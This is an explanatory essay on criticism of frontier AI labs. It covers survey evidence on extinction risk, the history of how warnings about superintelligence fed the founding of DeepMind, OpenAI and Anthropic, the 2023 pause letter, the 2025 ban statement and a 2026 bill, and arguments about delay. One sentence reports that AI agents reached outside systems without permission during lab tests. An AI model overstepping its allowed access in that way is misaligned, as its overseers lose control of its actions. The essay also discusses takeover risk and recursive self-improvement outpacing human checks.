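# Criticising AI Laboratories and Building AI: When Opposition Is Defensible and When It Backfires

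## Who criticises the AI laboratories, and what is in dispute

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Leaders of all three say publicly that the technology carries grave risks, but continue to build it. Their critics have little in common. Some want the work stopped, some think the warnings are marketing, and some run competing labs.

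OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded partly out of concern about an existing AI company. Demis Hassabis helped found DeepMind in 2010, and Google later bought it. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* recounts that OpenAI followed in 2015, partly because its backers, including Elon Musk, feared that Google would end up controlling AI. Dario Amodei then left OpenAI because he thought it took the dangers of AI too lightly, and started Anthropic in 2021.

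### What the labs are trying to build

The goal is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. The field has not agreed on a stricter definition. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) compares the companies' own definitions. OpenAI means systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, Google means AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft means AI that matches human performance at all tasks. A system could do most paid office work and still fail Microsoft's test on a task nobody pays for. It is also unclear whether the comparison is with an average person or the best in the field. The definition matters financially too, as the paper cites leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits.

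AGI is defined so loosely that people can look at the same models and disagree about whether it has arrived. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 22.3% said AGI already exists, while 52.4% thought reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll is far too small to show what the field believes, but it does show how much the definition leaves open to interpretation.

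Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Most arguments about extinction are about superintelligence, though people on all sides switch between the two terms.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement, might lead quickly from AGI to superintelligence. If each generation shortens the time to the next, people have less time to check each system before it builds its successor. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees disagreed about when it might happen and what to do about it, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth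 than the people inside the labs.

The labs are also in a race, in which each developer goes faster than it thinks safe because it expects its rivals not to wait. Shakeel Hashim of The Guardian calls this a prisoner's dilemma in a column that The Week excerpts in *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. Every lab would be better off if all of them slowed down. But a lab that slows down alone falls behind, and the world is hardly safer if the others carry on. So each lab has a reason to keep going whatever it expects the others to do.

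Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, disputes this description of the labs' position. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, he thinks the companies overestimate how far they face a pure coordination problem and could simply stop on their own. Whether he is right matters a good deal, because the labs' most common defence is that "someone else would do it anyway".

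### The camps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity, and he wants nobody to build one. His colleague Aaron Scher told the broadcaster TVW that people do not know how to make superintelligence safely, and that an attempt with present methods and understanding would go catastrophically wrong. On this view it makes little difference who runs the lab, because even a careful one would not know how to control its system. Senator Bernie Sanders also wants an immediate pause until scientists have set safety rules, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026).

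Amodei shares much of the fear but builds AI anyway. He presents Anthropic as the safety-first company and has repeatedly asked governments to regulate the industry, including Anthropic. His opponents call this hypocrisy. His position depends on the claim, which Yudkowsky's camp rejects, that it matters a great deal which company leads.

Timnit Gebru focuses on harms that have already happened. She co-led Google's Ethical AI team until 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper on the problems of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Critics who share her view object to biased facial recognition and hiring software, the exploitation of workers, mass surveillance, the environmental damage caused by data centres, and the growing power of a few technology companies. Some of them think concern about extinction is a distraction that lets the companies avoid responsibility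 for these harms.

Others say the technology is oversold. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has spent years calling warnings of AI catastrophe overblown. Those now giving such warnings include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with whom he shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In this dispute, hype means claims about a technology's power that go beyond the evidence, whether the speaker admires that power or fears it. Anti-hype is criticism that calls the technology weaker than claimed, and it can also go beyond the evidence.

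Critics who call AI "oversold" may mean that the systems are less capable than claimed or that the doomsday stories are silly, and someone can hold the second view without the first. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's own Frontier Risk Council, dismissed those stories as "sci-fi" in CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). His remark leaves open how good the models are.

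Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, wants AI development to go faster. In a 2023 essay he argued that earlier waves of automation created more jobs than they destroyed and that fears of extinction are overblown. He and his allies accuse people who warn about AI's dangers of being a front for regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve the established firms they are supposed to restrain. They also spend heavily on politics. Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded Leading the Future, a political fund that backs candidates friendly to AI and campaigns against those who want regulation.

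Brockman's name on that list is one reason not to assign each company to a single camp. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* reports that his chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023, was playing down the danger by mid-2025, and agreed in September 2026 that the pace should slow. Politicians do not divide neatly by ideology either. Sanders, a socialist, shared a platform that month with Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and both demanded tight restrictions on AI.

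In late 2026, the labs' own leaders were warning of catastrophe, most loudly in September, while their companies kept releasing stronger models. AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had reached outside systems without permission during tests by OpenAI and Anthropic. In November, a campaign specifically against Anthropic formed around a text called the MisAnthropic Statement.

### What AI researchers think of the danger

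The claim that AI could be catastrophic would be suspect if only the people selling AI believed it. Surveys of AI researchers, which the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016, provide evidence on whether the belief is more widely held. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest round. In December 2024, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues the year before. It received 2,052 replies (10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. It did not publish the results until September 2026.

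The question that made headlines was how likely advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Across its three versions, 1,489 people answered, and 51% of them put the chance at 10% or more. The median was 10%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to about 18%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, instead emphasises the spread of answers, with a quarter of respondents at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything, which seems fair as a description of views on the size of the risk.

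People often quote the figure wrongly. Scher described it on television as a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". The question also covered people surviving but permanently losing control of their affairs, and nobody can tell from the answers how much of the 10% applies to each outcome.

Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that the wording also affected answers in the 2023 round, when between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the question. The pooled 2024 figure of 51% is at the top of that range, so worry probably grew. The median on the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, but this probably overstates the growth, because people answer in round numbers and a modest shift of opinion can move the median from one round number to the next.

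Respondents put the 50% point for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans at 2042, but the 50% point for every occupation being open to automation at 2098. Anyone who believes the first date should give a similar one for the second, so researchers with worked-out forecasts would not produce a gap of 56 years. AI Impacts cannot fully explain the gap.

The other worry is that nine in ten of those invited did not reply, and alarmed researchers may have replied more often than the rest. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* with evidence from the 2023 round, which had a response rate of 15%. The invitation mentioned the future of AI progress but not risk. Stronger evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. This is good evidence against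 the idea that activists produced the number, though it comes from the earlier round. Selection can also bias results in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that such surveys draw too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes another survey, in which a University College London team asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them and found that existential threat was not their main concern. The two surveys asked different questions, and both results can be true. A person can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more, day to day, about misinformation.

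Grace herself sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable". She makes the more modest claim that they refute the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried, and the evidence supports her. Scott Alexander goes further on his blog Astral Codex Ten, using the survey to argue that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside. The survey is weak evidence for this, because AI Impacts thinks that frontier-lab researchers are probably underrepresented among the respondents, since the companies publish less than they used to. The survey does show that many people with no lab to promote take the danger seriously.

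### Whether a criticism is justified, and whether it helps

A criticism is justified if its claims are true, or at least well supported by what the critic could know at the time, and if it blames the right people. Whether making it helps is a separate question that depends on its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the critic had kept quiet.

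Whether a criticism is justified is a separate question from whether it does good. For example, a researcher's correct warning that a new training method is dangerous could make things worse if a rival company mainly learns from it that the method works. Campaigners could also do some good by wrongly accusing a lab of hiding its safety tests, if the lab then publishes all of them to clear its name.

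People in this dispute often conflate whether an argument is sound with whether it helps the labs. Guerrero-Saade, for example, called the doomsday arguments unsound and added that they help the labs recruit a certain kind of person. He may be right on both counts, but the arguments' usefulness for recruiting isn't evidence that they are unsound, because sound arguments could help the labs recruit just as well.

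The effects of criticism are also much harder to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the critic had stayed silent. The evidence includes founders' accounts of why they started a company, opinion polls from before and after a protest, and the order of events, all of which leave room for other explanations.

Criticism of AI development can backfire in at least six ways:

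1. Ambitious people hear that a technology could be immensely powerful and decide to build it, or to build it first.
2. Customers and investors hear that a product is dangerous and conclude that it must be good, a risk above all with what Lee Vinsel calls criti-hype, criticism that accepts the promoters' claims of power and only turns the promise into a threat.
3. The public hears an alarm, sees no disaster, and pays less attention to the next alarm.
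4. Lawmakers and journalists have limited time, and the hours they give to one harm are hours they do not give to another.
5. Critics go hardest after the lab that admits to a danger, so that others learn to keep quiet and people who want much the same thing end up fighting each other.
6. Protesters use tactics that ordinary people find repellent, and the cause loses support, including support for its moderates.

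## Whether early warnings about superintelligence helped create the laboratories

The people who first warned that superintelligence could kill everyone knew the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and some of them put money into the companies. On 3 February 2023, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky, one of the people who gave these warnings, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023). Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded when the idea was far outside respectable opinion, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai".

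Altman and Yudkowsky were publicly at odds by then, and the newsletter's writer read the post as a retort. Still, Altman knows why he started OpenAI, but he did not work at DeepMind, so what he says about that laboratory is weaker evidence.

### DeepMind and its first investors

DeepMind's founders do not seem to have needed a warning to want to build AGI. Shane Legg told TIME that he was a young software engineer when he first put a 50% chance on human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He had just read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who looks forward to such machines. Legg took the forecast seriously enough to start a doctorate in 2003, with a thesis called "Machine Super Intelligence".

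Demis Hassabis already had his own reasons for wanting to build AI. According to tianpan.co's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography, he has spent his life trying to find out why anything exists and how consciousness arises. During his doctorate he read *Ender's Game*, a novel about a boy genius who becomes responsible for the survival of humanity, and felt it had been written about him. He met Legg at University College London in 2009, and the next year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman.

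Legg also worried about the danger and went on to lead DeepMind's technical safety work on AGI. He therefore does not fit easily into an account where one group warns and another hears the warning and builds. His belief that AGI was coming led him both to worry about it and to help build it.

People who warned about superintelligence did help DeepMind get money. Peter Thiel, its first investor, was a donor to Yudkowsky's institute (now MIRI) and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events, according to Landau-Taylor (2025) in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a Palladium essay that blames the warners for the labs. Landau-Taylor adds that Jaan Tallinn, the most important donor among Yudkowsky's followers, was another critical early investor. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, Yudkowsky also helped introduce the founders to their first funder.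 These are later accounts, and one is an accusation, but they agree with each other and with Altman.

An introduction to Thiel from Yudkowsky's circle may have helped DeepMind a great deal in 2010, but it would have helped much less two years later. *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Mallaby's biography, explains that Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else would. By late 2012 he had decided against investing more, because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream for him. Even with his earlier investment, DeepMind ran short of money and sold itself to Google in 2014.

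### An argument about strategy in 2013

On 27 October 2013, five people met to argue about what MIRI should be doing: Yudkowsky; MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser; Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science student; Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics (MIRI, 2014). Karnofsky later sat on OpenAI's board.

Amodei disagreed with Yudkowsky about most of the technical questions. Yudkowsky described an AI that was told to maximise smiling faces and so covered the universe with them. Amodei and Steinhardt found this kind of failure implausible. They also thought it should not be too hard to inspect the internal state of an AI that only answered questions. Yudkowsky replied that programs' inner workings often start out opaque and researchers only later make them partly transparent. In MIRI's transcript, Amodei calls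 this the "linchpin" of the debate.

In a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander cites the meeting as proof that Amodei was discussing the danger long before he had a company to promote. The meeting supports that claim well, but it is weak evidence that Yudkowsky converted him, because Amodei spent much of it explaining why the problem looked more manageable than Yudkowsky believed.

The group also discussed whether talking about safety in public could be dangerous. Muehlhauser worried that "you can use FAI knowledge to build AGI and somebody will do that" (FAI, or friendly AI, was MIRI's name for AI with safe goals). Yudkowsky agreed, because he believed that about 90% of the work of making a friendly AI was building the AI, though to an unusually rigorous standard. Karnofsky was more hopeful. He hypothesised that people become serious and cooperative about a technology once they recognise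 it as dangerous, and he suggested looking for historical cases.

Yudkowsky used the story of Leo Szilard to show how hard it is to get attention. Szilard, a physicist, struggled to get anyone to take nuclear chain reactions seriously until Einstein sent a letter to President Roosevelt. But he did get attention in the end, and the American government responded by building the bomb, which is a bad result as a test of Karnofsky's hypothesis.

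### From Musk's warnings to OpenAI

The idea reached a wide public in 2014. In his best-seller *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Also in 2014, Elon Musk said that "we are summoning the demon" and called AI humanity's biggest existential threat.

Musk then attended a conference in Puerto Rico at the start of 2015, held by the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with such threats. Afterwards he gave $10 million for safety research. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford each had a budget of about $1 million a year, so Musk's gift would have covered both budgets for about five years. Landau-Taylor writes that at the conference, Musk and Ilya Sutskever,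 a prominent researcher, also signed an open letter on the importance of AI safety. Both helped found OpenAI later that year.

*Machine intelligence, part 1* (Altman, February 2015), published ten months before OpenAI was founded, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Altman wanted governments to regulate it and hoped that regulation would slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys, because so much seemed to depend on what happened with the first such machine. Anyone who believes this and considers himself one of the good guys has a reason to start a lab.

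By June Altman was telling an audience at Airbnb that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Galef (2015) reports in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* that he also said he would spend perhaps $100 billion on safety research if he were president.

Musk also had a personal motive. He and Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, argued bitterly about AI in the summer of 2015, according to Rivlin (2025) in the book *AI Valley*. They still moved in the same circle, and Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) report in *Ego, fear and money* that Page was a guest at Musk's birthday party that July. The quarrel alone does not explain why OpenAI was founded, because Musk's fear that Google would control AI only makes sense if he already thought AI would be enormously powerful, and he had been warning about that for a year.

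OpenAI launched in December 2015 and promised to spread the benefits of AI as widely as possible. Alexander shared OpenAI's fears, but within days he argued in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) that its remedy did not fit them. His parable describes a cheap nuclear device that usually blows up half the world if its maker gets anything wrong. The authorities want to stop any single country from monopolising it, so they post instructions to every household. Sharing a technology protects people against a monopoly, but it makes things worse if the main danger is an accident.

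### Anthropic

By 2017 Amodei was on OpenAI's two-person safety team. That July he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped the labs could cooperate. He hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as an ethics adviser, and Hedley proposed a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body modelled on NATO. Hedley told The New Yorker that Greg Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Alexander quotes this on Astral Codex Ten and traces the split at OpenAI to such disputes. Amodei, his sister Daniela and about a dozen colleagues left and started Anthropic in 2021.

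The early warnings about superintelligence contributed more to Anthropic's creation than to that of the other two labs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI's safety faction, and much of its early money came from effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good with its donations and had made AI risk a priority. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by one of the movement's largest donors, invested $500 million, according to Landau-Taylor. Alexander wrote in 2022 that most of a $580 million round had come from effective altruists and rationalists (the community around Yudkowsky's writings) whom Anthropic's safety pitch had convinced. Without that movement, people who left OpenAI might still have founded a company, but they would have needed other investors and a different purpose.

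### The charge that warnings recruit builders

Landau-Taylor sees this history as the same mistake made repeatedly. To make people fear superintelligence, those warning about it first had to persuade them that someone could build it and that it would be supremely powerful. Some of the people they persuaded were software entrepreneurs, who heard that AI was the key to the future and began working on it. The movement then supplied them with investors and staff. From 2015, effective altruists invited the heads of AI labs to speak and recruit at their conferences, and those leading the warnings only began to speak publicly against the labs in 2022. Landau-Taylor compares them to environmentalists whose opposition to nuclear power led to coal plants instead.

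He also says they could have known. In 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement, one of them MIRI's head, whether an awareness campaign might inspire people to speed up the research. By his account, both knew the argument and thought it entirely plausible, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh the harm. Only he reports this conversation, but it is believable because Muehlhauser raised a closely related worry in the meeting with Amodei that year. Landau-Taylor concedes one mistake. He had imagined safety researchers racing against foreign projects, but the competition turned out to be commercial and between American companies.

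Landau-Taylor's essay overstates its case in claiming that the warners "caused exactly the fate they claim they want to prevent". The fate they feared was extinction, and he himself sees no reason to think superintelligence is coming soon. He has a strong case that they helped found companies they now regret. He does not claim that this makes the warnings false, and he rates their premises from "pretty likely but not proven" to "very unlikely but not disproven".

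He expects the same thing to happen with governments. If campaigners convince the US government that AI will decide the future of humanity, he argues, it will fund military AI instead of stopping the research, as it has done with other powerful technologies for a century. Szilard's story supports his argument.

His case against delay is weaker. He says that American institutions are getting worse, so the government might be less competent to handle AGI in ten years than it is now. But many people who want to buy time want it for technical safety research, and that knowledge can build up even while governments decline.

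### What would probably have happened anyway

The boom in deep learning did not depend on fear of extinction. In 2012 a neural network (a program that learns from examples) from the University of Toronto won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its makers trained it on two graphics cards made for video games, and such chips became faster and cheaper per calculation every few years. Google, which already had a neural-network team, hired the Toronto group in 2013.

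People at the time already expected AI to advance. At the MIRI meeting, Steinhardt called neural networks "the hottest thing around", and Amodei guessed that Google would match human vision within 10 or 20 years. Neither thought Google needed to hear about superintelligence to make this progress.

So a rich company would very probably have built powerful AI even without the warnings, though perhaps at a different time and with a different number of rivals. In a discussion under the forum post *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities*, one commenter argues that if AGI is possible, market forces will produce it sooner or later, so the only choice was whether it came with a warning. This argument overlooks timing, which mattered most to the people who gave the warnings. If safety research needs time, it matters a great deal whether AGI arrives sooner or later.

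The best evidence that the people who warned about superintelligence affected the timing of AI development concerns language models. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017, but OpenAI bet on making it ever larger. Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as brute force, and DeepMind fell behind for a while because it underrated scaling around 2019, according to *Book review*. Amodei, who had been doing safety work at OpenAI, helped lead the scaling. He later told Fortune that the people who left OpenAI with him believed more computing power would greatly improve language models, with almost no limit.

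Nobody had planned this when OpenAI began. Altman told the investor Reid Hoffman in 2018 that OpenAI knew what it wanted to do and why, "but we had no idea how". Rivlin describes its staff at that point working on video games and on a robotic hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube. The documents and Altman's testimony support the claim that the warnings helped create OpenAI. The claim that OpenAI made large language models arrive earlier is an inference, based on the judgement that Google, which had the researchers and the money, would have been slow to make the same bet. It seems plausible that the models would have arrived a few years later without OpenAI, but not decades later, though this is a guess.

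The effect on the number of competitors is easier to see. Alexander speculated in 2022 that DeepMind had hoped to gather the best researchers in one place under cautious leaders, so that they could check their work without pressure from a rival. People who feared a careless race founded OpenAI, which ended any chance of that, and Anthropic, which became a third competitor.

### Whether to stay friends with the labs

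Alexander's 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten opened with a joke about the movement's resulting ties to AI companies. He imagined oil companies and environmentalists all belonging to one "fossil fuel community", going to the same parties and admiring each other's work, while Greta Thunberg might one day get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He compared this to AI, where two of the biggest safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest companies making AI more powerful.

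He takes the case for hostility seriously. Many people in AI safety think that AI could end the world, that nobody yet knows how to prevent this, and that delay is the best hope, so helping the labs looks like the opposite of what they should do. They could at least be cooler towards friends who take jobs making AI more powerful, and campaign for rules that hold the industry back, as restrictions have held back genetically modified crops in Europe and nuclear power in America. He rules out violence, which he thinks would lose all support immediately.

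But he favours keeping the alliance, mainly because shaming works best on companies that are sensitive to it. In 2022 he thought those were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, the lead would pass to firms such as Facebook, whose chief executive called talk of existential risk irresponsible, or to China. He asks whether people would rather have superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048. He says the dates are invented, but the answer depends on them. If a slowdown delayed superintelligence by thirty years instead of four, the less careful builder might still be the safer choice.

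The safety movement also had things to lose by opposing the labs. The labs funded safety teams that did good work, gave those teams access to the newest models, and were listening to a proposal for a common policy on publishing dangerous results. Hassabis had said he might slow down near superintelligence. Most AI researchers were neutral or friendly towards safety work. Alexander thought that if the movement attacked their field, they might come to see the movement the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

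He calls the argument for breaking with the labs "pretty slim", but his own history of the labs makes it stronger. When he compares OpenAI, Facebook and China, he takes the competitors as given, even though he had just explained that safety advocates kept creating and funding new ones. He also admits that OpenAI could not claim to be preventing a race, because its creation probably started one with DeepMind. Allies who cannot stop a lab from racing may still improve its safety work, but if they bring it money and talented staff, they also help it go faster.

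## Calls to halt development, from the 2023 pause letter to the 2025 superintelligence statement

In March 2023, less than a year after Alexander defended staying on good terms with the labs, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, then the strongest language model on the market.

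### The 2023 letter

The signatories wanted a pause that covered every important developer and could be verified by outsiders. If the labs did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose one. Labs and independent experts would spend the six months writing shared safety rules, strict enough that any system following them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Governments would meanwhile set up AI regulators, track large stocks of computing power, make developers liable for harm and fund safety research. Six months was very little time for all this, and the signatories did not explain what should happen if the rules were not ready.

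The signatories of the 2023 pause letter also cited OpenAI in support of their case. The company had recently written that at some point developers might need independent review before training new systems, and that the most advanced projects might have to limit how fast their computing power grew. The signatories said that this point had come.

The 2023 pause letter collected 31,810 signatures. Elon Musk signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, whose research institute, Mila, announced his support in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors, whose paper is the first in the letter's references, criticised it for overlooking the harms AI was already causing.

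No lab paused, and Musk announced a new one, xAI, that July. Because the pause was meant to include everyone, each lab could wait for the others to go first. Nobody had explained how to tell, before training a model, whether it would be more powerful than GPT-4. The letter may still have made AI risk a more respectable subject. Two months after it was published, Altman and other lab leaders signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, a research charity. But signing committed them to nothing, and only the timing suggests that the letter influenced them.

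### The 2025 statement and the book

The institute released its next major attempt, the much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*, in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that development will be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it.

The 2025 statement is narrower and more drastic than the 2023 letter. It leaves existing AI tools alone, but its ban on developing superintelligence has no end date, and the people who want to build superintelligence have to show that it is safe before anyone lifts the ban. The signatories do not define "broad scientific consensus". If researchers stay as divided about the risk as they were in the AI Impacts survey, the ban could last for decades.

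Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry, Hinton and Steve Bannon among the statement's first signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counts five Nobel laureates and describes the group as the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. One Future of Life Institute page gives 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, and another gives 134,015, perhaps because the pages date from different times. The statement's stated aim was to show how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. It did that well, but it did not get any lab to halt development.

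The institute also surveyed 2,000 American adults. According to *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% thought that superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. Before answering, respondents read a description of superhuman AI from an organisation that campaigns against building it, which may have affected their answers.

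In the same report, the institute cites two other polls that found similar unease. In a Quinnipiac poll, 69% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and in a YouGov poll, 37% were concerned that AI could end the human race. Most Americans seem to want more regulation. Support for a ban is less certain, because it might shrink if a pollster mentioned the medical advances a ban could delay. Most people do not expect a ban anyway. In the full results from the Future of Life Institute (2025), very few respondents thought superhuman AI would never be developed.

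A month before the statement, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares had published his long-standing argument as a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) summarises their demand as a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The treaty they propose would have no time limit, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with help from genetically engineered geniuses.

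Someone who puts the risk at 5% could reasonably sign the 2025 statement. The book's programme is much harder to justify at 5%, because it would also stop much useful and probably harmless research.

### The bill in Congress

In September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned the demand into a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). People who recklessly broke some of the bill's provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

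How much the bill would ban depends on how it defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's own summary, defines it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The Standard describes the House bill as covering AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields. Google and Microsoft use the term AGI for AI that merely matches people, so the summary's wording would ban AGI as well.

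The pause would also cover more than the word "advanced" suggests. It would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that GPT-4 probably crossed in 2022 and that the head of the new department would adjust each year. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems during the pause.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer, Swante Scholz. Scholz thinks existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. The employees' support carries some weight because they earn their living from the work they want to stop.

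Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the bill's prospects improved in November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, wanted a pause, regulation and a ban at the top of the party's agenda from the first day. On 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that superintelligence was arriving. Ansari replied that Congress could not wait until 2027, and Sanders added a national moratorium on data centres to his demands, as Common Dreams reported.

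In a Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency". According to Phillips (2026) in *Call Me A Radical*, he said voters "in every part of this country" had responded well to candidates who opposed its advance. Landes reports that about 33 local measures restricting data centres passed, but that voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. The votes are therefore weaker evidence for Sanders's claim than they look. Both versions of the bill were still in committee, and President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight, could veto it.

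### Three arguments for stopping

People who want a halt make several arguments that depend on different premises, and a low estimate of the risk weakens some of these arguments more than others.

The argument from expected loss is that building superintelligence soon might kill everyone, and that delay would lower this risk enough to save more lives on average than would be lost by waiting. Suppose the risk is 10% and a year of safety research would reduce it to 9%. One percent of 8.2 billion people is 82 million, so the year would save 82 million lives on average. If the risk is only 1% and a year of research reduces it by the same proportion, the year would save 8.2 million. That may be fewer than the number lost by waiting, so the argument can fail if the risk is low.

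Others object that nobody agreed to the risk. The Future of Life Institute complained in its launch release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, that companies were going ahead without "broad public consent". The premises are that it is wrong to expose people to a serious danger of death unless they have accepted it, personally or through a government that answers to them, and that the labs are exposing everyone without asking.

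This argument holds even if extinction is unlikely. Drivers put pedestrians at some risk without asking them, so some risks must be small enough not to require consent, but that threshold is low. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has long treated a yearly death risk of 1 in 10,000 as the most that an industry may impose on a member of the public. A 1% chance of extinction would expose every person alive to a hundred times that risk, even if they faced it only once. The argument therefore holds at estimates well below the surveyed researchers' median of 10%, though not at one in a million.

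The objection that no technology could get the consent of eight billion people does not apply to the 2025 statement, whose signatories ask for strong public support rather than unanimity. Democracies often approve dangerous projects on that basis. A harder problem is that people with fatal illnesses have not consented to a delay either. Most people think it is worse to endanger someone than to fail to rescue them, but a government that bans superintelligence also prevents others from attempting the rescue. The consent argument therefore makes a good case for asking the public's permission, but not for a permanent ban, since the public might say yes.

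The third argument is that extinction is irreversible. If people wait, they can still build superintelligence later, but if they build it and die, they cannot try again. Living under the permanent control of an AI would also be irreversible. This gives people a reason to wait even if they think the technology is probably safe, as long as they make progress on safety in the meantime. Without that progress, they would face the same risk later.

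If the risk of extinction is 1%, its irreversibility could justify months of extra testing but hardly a generation's delay. Delay also has irreversible effects, because people who die of cancer while the labs wait cannot be brought back. But only extinction would also prevent later generations from existing, so the argument for delay is much stronger for people who care about those generations.

### What a year's delay costs

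About 60 million people die each year out of a world population of about 8.2 billion. If superintelligence would end all those deaths as soon as it arrived, which is an extremely generous assumption, a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths, while extinction would kill 8.2 billion people. Among people now alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 60 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.7 percentage points. If the risk started at 10%, for example, the delay would have to bring it below about 9.3%.

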